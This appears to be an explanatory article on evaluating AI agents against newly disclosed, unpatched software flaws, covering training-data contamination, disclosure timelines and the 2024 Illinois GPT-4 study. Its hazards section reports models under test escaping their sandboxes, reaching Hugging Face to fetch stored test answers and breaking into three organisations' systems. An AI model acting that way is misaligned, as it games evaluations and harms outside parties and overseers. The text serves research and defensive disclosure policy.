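# Hazards of testing AI agents on recently disclosed, still-unpatched vulnerabilities

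## Why the newest flaws give the cleanest test and the greatest risk

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something it should forbid, such as giving an ordinary user full control of a computer. An exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw to do this. A proof of concept shows only that an outsider can trigger the flaw, often by making the program crash, and gives no control. Maintainers fix the flaw by changing the code, and users receive the fix, called a patch, in a software update.

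A flaw is a zero-day vulnerability while the maintainers do not know about it. Once it is public, it becomes a one-day or N-day vulnerability (the terms are synonyms). Most N-days already have a fix, but the fix protects only the computers that have installed it. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) defines one-days as "disclosed but not patched in a system". The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and a given system receiving it. The last part of that gap, when the update is available but owners have not yet installed it, is the patch-adoption lag.

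AI companies and universities now regularly test whether large language models can attack N-days. The tester gives a model some tools, usually a command line and a text editor, and lets it work alone. A model working this way is an agent, and the full record of its reasoning, commands and outputs is a transcript. N-days are convenient test material because testers can use the patched version of the program to score the attack. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws, a proof of concept counts only if it crashes the unpatched program and does not crash the patched one. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), a team at the AI company Anthropic, attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days.

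A model's training data may describe an old flaw, so a successful attack on it could be plain recall. A new flaw removes that doubt, but many people have not patched it yet. Anyone who runs such a test has to decide how recent the flaws should be and how much of the result to publish.

### The life of a flaw

In the orderly case, called coordinated disclosure, a researcher finds a flaw, reports it privately to the maintainers, and keeps quiet while they write a fix. Finders often set a deadline, commonly 90 days. The fix enters the source code and then ships in an update. The maintainers publish an advisory, a short notice of what they repaired, and the flaw receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Finally, users install the update.

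These steps rarely fall on the same day. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 148* (2026) announced a batch of repaired flaws and their CVE numbers on 24 February 2026, the day that version came out, but Firefox's source code is public, so attentive readers could have seen repairs earlier. Among the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap between the public fix and the release was 19 days. For the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the CVE usually follows "a month or so" after the fix lands in a public release, according to *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* by Greg KH (2026), one of the kernel's maintainers. Fixes take an even longer route to Android phones, which run a modified Linux kernel. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) describes how each fix passes from the main Linux code through long-term releases and Google's Android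 branches into the phone makers' firmware, which can take months.

An exploit can become public after a flaw is fixed but before the fix reaches most users, as happened in spring 2026 with the Linux flaw CVE-2026-31431, or "Copy Fail". Researchers at the security firm Theori found it with an AI scanning tool, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. The fix must have been in a Linux release by 25 April, because the kernel's CVE team gives numbers only to released fixes, and the flaw had its number by that day, when a code change that Alexander quoted on a security mailing list gave it a severity score. Theori went public within days. Its exploit came out before the Linux distributions, the packaged versions that most people run, had patches ready. Two people from the firm later discussed the reasons with Wilson (2026) in *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*. Updates began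 to reach users that Thursday. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack and gave federal agencies until 15 May to patch it, according to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026). Microsoft's fix for the Linux system built into Windows was not due until 12 May.

"Disclosed" can mean the day the code for the fix became public, the day the CVE appeared or the day an exploit came out, and these may be weeks apart. The earliest date matters for what a model could have memorised. Users' safety depends on when they could install the update and whether they did.

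### How the answers reach a model

Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, where a flaw leaves many traces. The patch comes with a message explaining it. The advisory and the CVE entry follow, then researchers' write-ups and, for some flaws, working exploits. This material can appear quickly. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of an exploit for one patched Firefox flaw, appeared on 6 March 2026, ten days after the Firefox 148 update. For Copy Fail, the vulnerability tracker CVEFeed came to list 678 public proofs of concept or exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub.

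Contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or close hints to them, in a model's training data, which makes the model look more capable than it is. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a study of agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, warns that testers may overestimate an agent's ability to explore and reason if the target, its write-up or related exploit material was in the training data. Keeping the test questions secret does not solve this. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that test writers in cybersecurity work from public documents, so a private test can be compromised from the moment it is created, because the model may already have read those documents.

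Disclosure dates help show whether a model could have learned about a flaw in training. A model's training data contain little or nothing from after its cutoff, and it cannot recall an advisory that had not yet been written. Fang and colleagues reported that 11 of their 15 flaws came after GPT-4's cutoff of 6 November 2023. For each model it tests, *PentestEval* (2025) separates flaws disclosed before the cutoff from those disclosed later or never. Comparing dates can also catch attacks that could be mistaken for discoveries. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents discover vulnerabilities, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a working attack based on a flaw that had been public for more than two years before the model's cutoff.

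The cutoff is not always known exactly, though. Some companies publish none, so for the model GLM-5.2, *MobileCybench* had to use the test date instead and treat every earlier advisory as possibly known. Other companies name only a month, in which case *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) leaves out all flaws from that month. *AgentXploit* (2026) does not claim that its test is free of contamination, because its authors could not determine what data the model had trained on. A fix is also often public before its CVE appears, so the training data may include the patch for a flaw whose CVE came out two weeks after the cutoff. A safety margin solves part of the problem. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, added 30 days to the newest cutoff among its models, 31 January 2026, which made 2 March its earliest eligible date.

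An agent with a web browser can still find the answer during the test by reading a write-up published the day before, whatever its training cutoff. Shehada and Qian switched off web search and restricted internet access to prevent this. Angulo and colleagues add that someone also has to read the transcripts, because lookups show up there.

How much contamination distorts results in practice is uncertain, despite the worry about it. Wang and colleagues compared four models' success on flaws from before and after each model's cutoff and found no statistically significant difference. The comparison could have missed a moderate effect, because each newer group held only 88 to 142 flaws, of which the models reproduced 4 to 11. GPT-4.1 had the largest gap, reproducing 9.7% of older flaws and 5.6% of newer ones. Wang and colleagues also argue that the reasoning needed to reproduce a flaw is not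 publicly available for training. That argument would weaken if researchers started publishing complete transcripts, which contain much of that reasoning.

### The window of usable flaws

Call the model's training cutoff *c* and the date of the test *t*. To avoid contamination, the test should use only flaws disclosed after *c*. To protect users, a study can also set a waiting period *w*, the minimum age a fix must reach before the study uses the flaw or publishes details of it. Wang and colleagues included only flaws with patches at least three months old, and Xiao and colleagues required their Firefox fixes to have been public for 90 days. The usable flaws are then those disclosed between *c* and *t* − *w*, a window of

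*t* − *c* − *w* days.

Suppose a model's training cutoff is 1 January 2026, the test takes place on 1 July, and testers must wait 90 days after a flaw is disclosed before using it. The wait excludes every flaw disclosed after 2 April, which leaves 91 of the 181 days between cutoff and test. The excluded flaws are the newest, so they are the least likely to have leaked into any training data and the most likely to be unpatched on somebody's computer. A 181-day wait would exclude every flaw disclosed after the cutoff.

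Other precautions also shorten the window. A 30-day margin after the cutoff, as in *Harness or Model?*, reduces the 91 days to 61. The formula also places the public fix and the update on the same day. A stricter tester would require the first readable trace of the fix to fall after the cutoff, and would start the waiting period only when users could install the update. With the 19-day gap typical of the Firefox fixes, that removes another 19 days and leaves 42.

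The choice of start date affects how long users have to install a fix before publication. Xiao and colleagues counted their 90 days from when a fix appeared in Mozilla's source code. When they published on 8 June 2026, Firefox 149, which contained three of their 18 fixes, had been available to users for 76 days.

The window also shrinks from its start, because each new model tends to have a later cutoff. In the example, a model with a cutoff of 1 April instead of 1 January would leave a single usable day. When a study compares several models, the latest cutoff sets the start of the window for all of them. *Harness or Model?* had to guard against a model with too late a cutoff. One Gemini model had a cutoff in March 2026, after the study's eligibility date, and would have voided the control if a provider had silently substituted it. The study's software therefore checked the identity of the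 served model before each batch of runs. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, only three distinct flaws in the collection fell after the cutoffs of the models tested.

Testers can always collect new flaws. On 24 July, Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, had 481 to sort through from less than a month, for the kernel alone. But each new set again consists of flaws from the past few months, so the testers again end up with attacks on software that many people have not updated. By the time a set is old enough to publish with little worry, newer models may well have trained on its contents.

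### What a study can release

A study of this kind produces other material besides a score. The table lists what the researchers could publish, how each item could help a reader check the result, and how it could help an attacker.

| Material | For a reader checking the result | For an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit | Direct proof: run it and see | A finished tool against every unpatched system |
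| The transcript | Evidence of whether the agent worked the attack out, looked it up or cheated | The route to the exploit, dead ends included, and often the exploit itself |
| Prompts and agent code | The means to repeat the method on other flaws | A method that may also work on next month's flaws |
| The vulnerable test environment | The same test under the same conditions | A ready-made practice target |
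| Names of the flaws that proved exploitable | Dates to compare with the cutoff, and a starting point for an independent attempt | A shortlist of flaws worth the effort |
| Totals only | Very little; the reader has to trust the authors | Knowledge that the attack is feasible, and perhaps its price |

Naming the flaws that an agent exploited in tests could help attackers even though the CVE catalogue is public, because sorting the catalogue takes work. Sultan used a language model to triage the 481 kernel flaws and concluded that none was a true industry-wide emergency, so an attacker faces a long list with few obvious targets. Official ratings are an imperfect guide. Microsoft had put 14 of the 21 Windows flaws that Xiao and colleagues tested in its two lowest categories for likelihood of exploitation, yet Anthropic's model Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14. A list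 of names would let attackers correct such ratings, but it would also help defenders decide what to patch first.

An exploit becomes less dangerous as people install the update, but good prompts and agent code can be reused on the next flaw. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt from the public version of their paper at OpenAI's request. It is doubtful how much such secrecy still achieves, because the less guidance a model needs, the less there is to withhold. Shehada and Qian gave their agents the public fix, the goal and instructions for using the test machine, but no advice on technique. Xiao and colleagues describe their Windows set-up as "deliberately minimal".

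A test environment has some value to both kinds of reader even for open-source programs, whose old versions are free to download. Fang and colleagues dropped flaws because of missing dependencies, broken software containers or vague descriptions, and an attacker would run into the same problems.

The hardest decision is whether to publish transcripts. Testing on flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff is meant to show that the answer was not in its training data, but only the transcript can show that the model did not look the answer up during the run. If a study's transcripts stay private, readers have to take part of its central claim on trust. A possible compromise is to let some outsiders review the transcripts confidentially.

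### The hazards of running the test

Even a study that publishes nothing can do harm while the test is running, partly because testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had done so in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models under test got out of their closed network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain stored solutions to the test.

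That prompted another company, Anthropic, to search through 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more mundane failure, in which a misconfiguration left test machines connected to the internet and models that had been told they were offline broke into the real systems of three organisations. After a later review, Anthropic put the number of incidents at four. The company promised to release one lightly redacted transcript, held back the others to protect the organisations affected, and was discussing full access for METR, an independent evaluation group. These tests did not depend on freshly disclosed flaws. An agent that escapes with a working exploit for unpatched software could do more damage, because the systems it meets outside may have the same flaw.

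Stored exploits can also be stolen. In February 2026 a US court sentenced a former general manager at a defence contractor to 87 months in prison. He had taken eight exploit components from his employer over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He was a senior insider with legitimate access. Unlike the contractor, a university group or an AI company is not in the business of making such tools, but a research team that withholds its exploits from publication still has copies that an insider could steal. Deleting the files would remove the risk, but nobody could check those exploits later.

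## Google Project Zero's 90-day rule and other disclosure policies

Security researchers were arguing about when to publish details of a flaw long before anyone tested AI agents. The 90-day deadline that many of them use is most closely associated with Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products.

### From 90+30 to a single deadline

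Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors decide when a flaw should become public. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws, according to Project Zero's FAQ (2019, last updated July 2025). The team therefore gives each vendor a deadline along with the report. In its early years, it published the details as soon as a patch came out, or after 90 days if none did.

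In 2021 Project Zero added a 30-day delay to its disclosure process. Under the resulting *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days from the report to make a patch available to users. If it met the deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. If it missed the deadline, the team published on day 90. A vendor that needed up to 14 more days could ask for a grace period, which moved publication to day 120. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had only 7 days to release a patch, but the team still waited 30 days after a patch that met this deadline.

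The 90 days were meant to press the vendor to develop a patch, and the 30 days to give users time to install it, which can take days or weeks in a complex corporate network. Tim Willis of Project Zero described the two periods as time for "patch development" and "patch adoption" in a statement quoted in The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion*.

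Fixes can also be delayed as they pass from one company to another, as happens with Android phones. Willis (2025) called this delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero began announcing the vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of reporting each vulnerability. The announcements gave no technical details.

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced the two delays with one and removed the grace period. The team now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists and however new it is, a policy that Silvanovich (2026) calls "Full 90" in *Policy and Disclosure*. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Flaws under active attack still have the 7-day deadline in Google's general policy. The team may also publish earlier if others have already made the details public, and will do so if the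 vendor asks. It still allows rare exceptions for hardware, such as the 216 days once given for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

How much time users have to install a fix before the details come out now depends on how fast the vendor works:

| Patch reaches users on | 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 30 days | 70 days | 40 days | 10 days |
| Day 47 | 30 days | 43 days | 13 days | None; details out 17 days before the patch |
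| Day 83 | 30 days | 7 days | None; details out 23 days before the patch | None; details out 53 days before the patch |

Full 90 is therefore better than the old rule for customers of fast vendors and worse for customers of slow ones. By 2028, even a vendor that patches in 20 days will leave its users only 10 days to install the patch before disclosure.

Silvanovich gives up the guaranteed wait because language models have made it so quick to work out a flaw from its patch. She treats the assumption of no delay between patch and exploit as a "reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that view, waiting after the patch protects few people and can create a false sense of secrecy. Another reason is that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

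Vendors warned that immediately shortening the disclosure period would expose unfixed flaws while they were still rebuilding their repair processes. They also said that a strict deadline would push Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, and that some companies would stop trying if they could not meet it. Project Zero accepted that secrecy still has some short-term value, so it is shortening the period in steps.

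### What Anthropic and OpenAI commit to

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own policies for disclosing flaws they find in other people's software, increasingly with their own models. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days after Project Zero's announcement, cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. It keeps the 7-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic reasoned that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

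Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic kept a separate waiting period after the patch, though it shortened this from 45 days to 30. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the wait is meant to give users time to install the fix before exploitation details become public. The company may publish sooner if the details are already known or would help defenders stop an ongoing attack. It may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to deploy or the software unusually widespread.

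The wording is not entirely clear about what happens on the day a patch is released. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic says it aims to share details with defenders at the deadline or once a patch is out, "whichever comes first". VulnCheck, a security company, quoted an earlier version of that sentence when it complained that the policy contradicted itself. One way to reconcile the passages is for Anthropic to issue a brief notice when the patch comes out and a full technical account 30 days later.

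The deadlines have also been hard to keep. VulnCheck counted ten findings still unpublished after the 90-day limit, and in November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The number of reports helps explain the delays. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some reports were only days old, so the share patched should rise, but strict deadlines on this many reports could make many unpatched flaws public.

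OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed dates. OpenAI reports flaws privately and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It reserves the right to publish without consent in some cases, such as when attackers are using the flaw or the vendor does not respond. The policy contains no waiting period after a patch. A vendor could agree to publication on the day of the patch, or never agree.

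OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) said the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which maintainers might need longer to repair properly. Project Zero and Anthropic also expected more bugs but drew the opposite conclusion about deadlines. In June 2025, OpenAI was concerned with how long a good repair takes, while in late 2026 the other two were concerned with how soon an attacker would find the same flaw. Both concerns are real, and a longer deadline gives maintainers more time to repair a flaw but also gives attackers more time to find it.

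### A test on a public flaw has nothing to report

All three organisations wrote these rules for people who discover flaws. Project Zero counts its days from the report to the vendor, and the two AI companies limit their policies to flaws they discover themselves. A team that tests an agent on an N-day did not discover the flaw, which the vendor already knows about and has usually fixed. The team has no report to send, so no deadline requires it to publish or to wait.

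The provisions closest to this case apply when others have already made a flaw's details public. Project Zero may then publish them, and Anthropic may shorten its wait, so both would allow publication at once. But these provisions fit poorly because they cover information about a flaw, and a successful test also produces a working exploit, which may not exist anywhere else even when the advisory is public.

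Researchers have had to choose their own waiting periods instead. Xiao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each waited three months, which matches the traditional vendor deadline, but because fixes already existed, these waits served the same purpose as Project Zero's 30-day wait. Disclosure rules do apply if an agent attacking an old flaw finds that the fix is incomplete or comes across a new flaw nearby, since the team then has a discovery to report like any other.

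### Publishing everything or waiting

Supporters of full publication say it makes vendors fix flaws faster. By July 2025 Project Zero had put a 90-day deadline on 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a patch, so it counts 95.5% as fixed under deadline. It also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures, and vendors may have had other reasons to speed up, but the contrast with the earlier six-month waits is large. The argument is weaker for a test on an N-day, because the vendor has already released a patch. Publication could at most put pressure on the companies that still have to pass the patch on and the owners who have not installed it.

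Publishing the details of a vulnerability also helps defenders check that a fix works, look for signs of an attack and decide which updates are urgent. Attackers study patches closely and soon work out what was wrong, while most defenders lack the resources to do the same analysis. Project Zero also argues that open research on modern attacks leads to better protections and trains new researchers, at a time when people who develop attacks have growing incentives to keep their methods private. Studies of AI agents also need openness so that readers can check the results.

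A team can meet a small part of that need while it waits. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic lists a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the finding. When the company publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was listed. Researchers could do the same with exploits and transcripts, which would reveal later changes to the evidence but would not show that an exploit works.

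The main argument for delaying disclosure is that it protects users who have not yet updated. Publishing a finished exploit also gives it to people who could not have written it. Project Zero replied in 2025 that its proofs of concept are almost never ready for use in an attack. They usually cover one step of several, and anyone skilled enough to complete the rest could have managed without them. That argument depends on the remaining work being difficult, which is much less certain when an agent can do it.

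When agents make exploits easy to write, the argument for delay is also weaker, because an attacker with a capable agent can work from the patch without the published exploit. A waiting period then mostly protects against people who would run a ready-made exploit but would not or could not build one with an agent. The amount of protection depends on how many real attacks reuse published exploits.

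### When a rumour is enough

Open-source projects find secrecy especially hard because they write their code in public. They usually rely on an embargo, an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to say nothing until a set date. In parts of the Linux kernel, developers commit the fix openly without mentioning its importance and explain it only to a closed list of security engineers.

This practice failed in May 2026, soon after Copy Fail. Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes for that flaw were insufficient and quietly shared a further patch, as was usual. An outside researcher known as _SiCk noticed the change, understood what it repaired and published what he had found. *vulnerability embargos are dead* (jericho, 2026) retells his account, which says that others had spotted the same commit before he did.

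In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and a core maintainer of the programming language OCaml, gave his own agents only a rough idea of a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. They found it, as he describes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit these days* (Madhavapeddy, 2026). *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one agent had a working exploit against a local test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy then proposed the fix in public so that others could review it, and within about ten minutes his live web server was receiving probes that matched the flaw. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the public fix to 14 August, and Madhavapeddy announced the release on 22 August. For about a week, attackers could read the fix while users had no release to install.

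An embargo is supposed to give developers time to fix a flaw by hiding its details. If an agent can recover those details from a hint, the flaw's existence has to stay secret too, which is much harder because reviewers, packagers and affected users all have to be told something. Madhavapeddy (2026) wrote in a short post that "the fix is less important than the knowledge of its existence". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, agreed that discovery this fast looks incompatible with current embargoes. The security expert Bruce Schneier relayed the argument to his readers in September in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026).

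The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Web servers constantly receive automated probes for common types of flaw, so the timing of probes in one server's logs does not prove that the public fix prompted them. Even if it did, the attackers had the whole fix to work from, which is far more information than a rumour. The experiment with the agents tests the claim more directly, but it involved one flaw of a familiar type and a maintainer who knew the code.

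Some maintainers had already reached a similar position. In a May 2026 message to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), one writer proposed treating any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and no longer embargoing it. The writer said the Linux kernel project and the makers of three widely used domain-name servers seemed to agree. But in an exchange among Linux developers, one participant argued that once the easy flaws are gone, even the best models need guidance from someone who knows the project, and otherwise produce mostly harmless findings.

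According to a summary by a reader of Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing continuously, and "virtual patching", in which a filter in front of a server blocks the attack before anyone has updated the software. Small projects may struggle with these measures. He noted that their maintainers often lack access to the strongest models. One open-source maintainer also complained that GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE number, up from two or three days.

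Project Zero faced an early form of the rumour argument in 2025, when it began announcing reports before a fix existed. In the Hacker News discussion *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), the commenter woodruffw pointed out that a small, stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could be security fixes, so news of a report would lead attackers straight to the right one. Willis had called the notices "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That description was easier to defend when an expert needed several weeks to turn an alert into an exploit. Anthropic's public list reveals less because it omits the project's name until the disclosure period ends.

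## The 2024 Illinois study of 15 disclosed flaws

Research on AI agents and N-days largely began in April 2024 with a short paper from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, 15 known flaws in open-source software, and it exploited 13 of them. The result is now outdated as a measure of what models can do. By June 2026, a model from Anthropic had built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, a much harder task. The paper still matters because the researchers kept most of their evidence private, and within days people were arguing about what they had shown.

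### One agent and 15 flaws

Fourteen of the flaws came from the CVE catalogue. The fifteenth, ACIDRain, came from a 2017 academic paper, and attackers had used a form of it in a $50 million attack on a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the 15 were in web applications, and others were in Python packages and in runc, which runs software containers. Eight were rated high or critical in severity. The researchers chose open-source programs because they could rebuild the vulnerable versions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack harms nobody.

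The agent was 91 lines of code built around a loop in which the model chose an action, received the result and chose the next action. It could operate a web browser, type commands in a terminal, edit files, run code, read web search results and retrieve the CVE description of the flaw. Its prompt, of roughly 800 words, encouraged it to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited if at least one of five attempts worked, and judged success by hand.

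GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws on that measure and succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, so a success cost about $8.80, compared with the $25 that the researchers estimated for half an hour of an expert's time. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models never succeeded. Neither did ZAP or Metasploit, two common security tools that the researchers used as vulnerability scanners, but that comparison is weak because the scanners could not run on several of the flaws.

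Without the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, or 7%, though it correctly identified five. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw was harder for the agent than exploiting one. They also suggested that GPT-4's lead over the other models might be an "emergent capability", an ability that appears suddenly as models improve, but said this needed more investigation.

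### Eleven flaws from after the cutoff

According to the dates in the paper, the 11 flaws from after GPT-4's cutoff became public between 31 January and 18 March 2024. GPT-4 exploited nine of them (82%) and all four of the older ones. Contamination could produce that pattern, but the authors gave more ordinary explanations for the two failures. The agent could not navigate the menus of one program, and the detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese. The sample of four older flaws is also too small for the difference to mean much.

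The publication dates may also make the test look slightly stronger than it was. Two of the 11 flaws, in the Python package Astropy and the monitoring tool Hertzbeat, have CVE numbers from 2023, so someone knew about them well before they were published in 2024. Code fixing them could have been online before the cutoff.

All 11 flaws had been disclosed at most 71 days before the paper appeared on 11 April, four of them between 24 and 30 days before. A 90-day wait like the one Xiao and colleagues later used would have limited the team to flaws disclosed between the cutoff on 6 November 2023 and 12 January 2024, and its set contained none from that period.

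### What the team withheld

Fang and colleagues named the flaws but published no transcripts, exploits or agent code. They reported the average number of actions per flaw and briefly described a few runs. Their ethics statement explains only the missing prompts, which they withheld because OpenAI, which heard about the findings before publication, asked them to. They offered to share the prompts on request. They added that many machine learning and security papers leave out such details for ethical reasons, citing the 2020 GPT-3 paper as an example. The statement does not mention transcripts, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI objected to those too.

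The Illinois team had run into the same problem with another group's work. An evaluation by Mary Phuong and colleagues had found much weaker hacking ability, and the team could not work out why because the details of the agent it tested were not public. They guessed that the prompt made most of the difference, but they withheld their own prompt from readers.

Researchers rarely say openly that they are withholding something for safety. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audits papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Of the 54 papers covered in its 2026 version, 39% released their code, only 7% withheld it or restricted access for security reasons, and 43% did not mention availability.

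Withholding the transcripts also makes small errors hard to resolve, because readers can't count the results themselves. Fang and colleagues report that without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the flaws from after the cutoff. There were 11 such flaws, and no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage, although 5 out of 9 does.

### Skill or search

Ten days after the paper came out, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). In February, he had complained in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024) that the same group had withheld its prompts and test websites in an earlier study. This time he objected that the agent could search the web, where he had found public exploits for 11 of the flaws (not the same 11 that came after the cutoff). Most were a few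 lines long, and each was linked from the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue that adds detail to CVE records. That entry was often the first result on Google.

The training cutoff could not rule out such lookups. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 acted as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that combined existing material, and that the study had not shown it could write its own exploits.

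Some of the study's results fit his explanation well. Fang and colleagues took the fall from 87% to 7% as a sign that finding flaws is the hard part, but an agent without the description also doesn't know which exploit to search for. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4 identified five flaws without the description but exploited only one of them. An agent that could write exploits unaided should have done better, unless the descriptions contained details that it had not worked out. The other models' scores of zero are weak evidence either way, because finding an exploit online and running it also takes skill with tools, and the researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 and the open-source models were bad at using them.

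Other evidence counts against Rohlf's argument. His list of the flaws, included in a copy of his post on the website CTFIOT, shows no public exploit for the one in Peering Manager, a tool for network operators. GPT-4 exploited that flaw, which became public four months after the model's cutoff. If public exploits existed for 11 flaws and the agent succeeded on 13, it must have succeeded on at least two without one. ACIDRain may be one of these, but an academic paper had described that attack years before the cutoff. The Peering Manager result is harder to reconcile with Rohlf's argument, although the flaw's advisory may have left the agent little to work out.

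Rohlf also tested GPT-4 with only a CVE description, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public proofs of concept supplied. But he reported only one such test and did not publish his prompt or the model's output, so nobody can check his result either. One failure would not be surprising anyway, since the Illinois agent failed in 60% of its attempts with all its tools.

For the owner of an unpatched server, it hardly matters whether an agent wrote its exploit or found a published one. Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, a message to the Dailydave security mailing list, similarly argued that what matters is the race between people exploiting flaws and people patching them, and he expected the patchers to lose. The distinction matters more for predicting what an agent can do in the first days after disclosure, before anyone has posted an exploit. If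 GPT-4 depended on published exploits, it added little danger during that period.

### What would have settled the argument

The prompt could have shown whether the researchers gave the agent hints or told it to search, but not what the agent then read. Rohlf does not say whether he asked for a copy of the prompt.

The transcripts would have shown whether the agent opened a page containing an exploit before it attacked. The agent made five attempts at each of the 15 flaws, and about 30 of the 75 succeeded, so one person could have read the transcripts of every success. An expert interviewed by Gregory (2024) wondered whether the agent had really worked without human intervention, and the transcripts would have shown that too.

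The risk of publishing the transcripts varied from flaw to flaw. Where the National Vulnerability Database already linked to an exploit, a transcript containing the same few lines would have given attackers almost nothing new. Rohlf thought that releasing any of the research was safe, since attackers probably had similar tools and secrecy mainly deprived defenders of information. Daniel Kang, one of the study's authors, told Dark Reading, in *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), that the agent did not unlock anything "an expert human couldn't do". That offers some reassurance about expert attackers, but not about less skilled ones. For Peering Manager, the transcript might have contained the first public exploit for a flaw that was 30 days old. Full transcripts could also have exposed the prompt that OpenAI wanted to keep private.

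The team could have released less and still answered most of the criticism. A list of the agent's searches and the pages it opened, without its commands, would have shown whether it had found a public exploit. An attacker could have found the same pages by searching for the CVE number. Readers would have had to trust that the list was complete, but they already had to trust the team about much more.

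The researchers could also have rerun the test with the agent cut off from everything except the target, and reported that success rate too. At $3.52 an attempt, 75 attempts would have cost about $264. They had already made a similar comparison by removing the CVE description, and a comparison without web access would not have helped attackers.

They could also have offered the transcripts on request, as they did the prompts. According to *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024), Kang suggested a similar approach for the models themselves, with a limited version for the public and a less restricted one for authorised developers.

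### The follow-up study

The researchers do not seem to have replied to Rohlf directly. Adams' article, which the university published on 2 May, covers the April paper but not the criticism. The group's next paper, released in June, came closer to answering him. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a planning agent that directs several specialised ones. The flaws were already public, and "zero-day" in the title meant only that nobody told the agents what the flaws were. All of them dated from after the model's cutoff, and four had been in the April study. This time the researchers said they had "manually ensured" that the agents did not search for the flaws online.

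The team of agents exploited 53% of the flaws within five attempts. The researchers also gave the April agent descriptions of the same flaws, and it exploited roughly three-quarters of them. If that agent was also barred from searching, the result answers much of Rohlf's objection. But the researchers mention the ban only when describing the new agents, so it is unclear whether the April agent could look up exploits.

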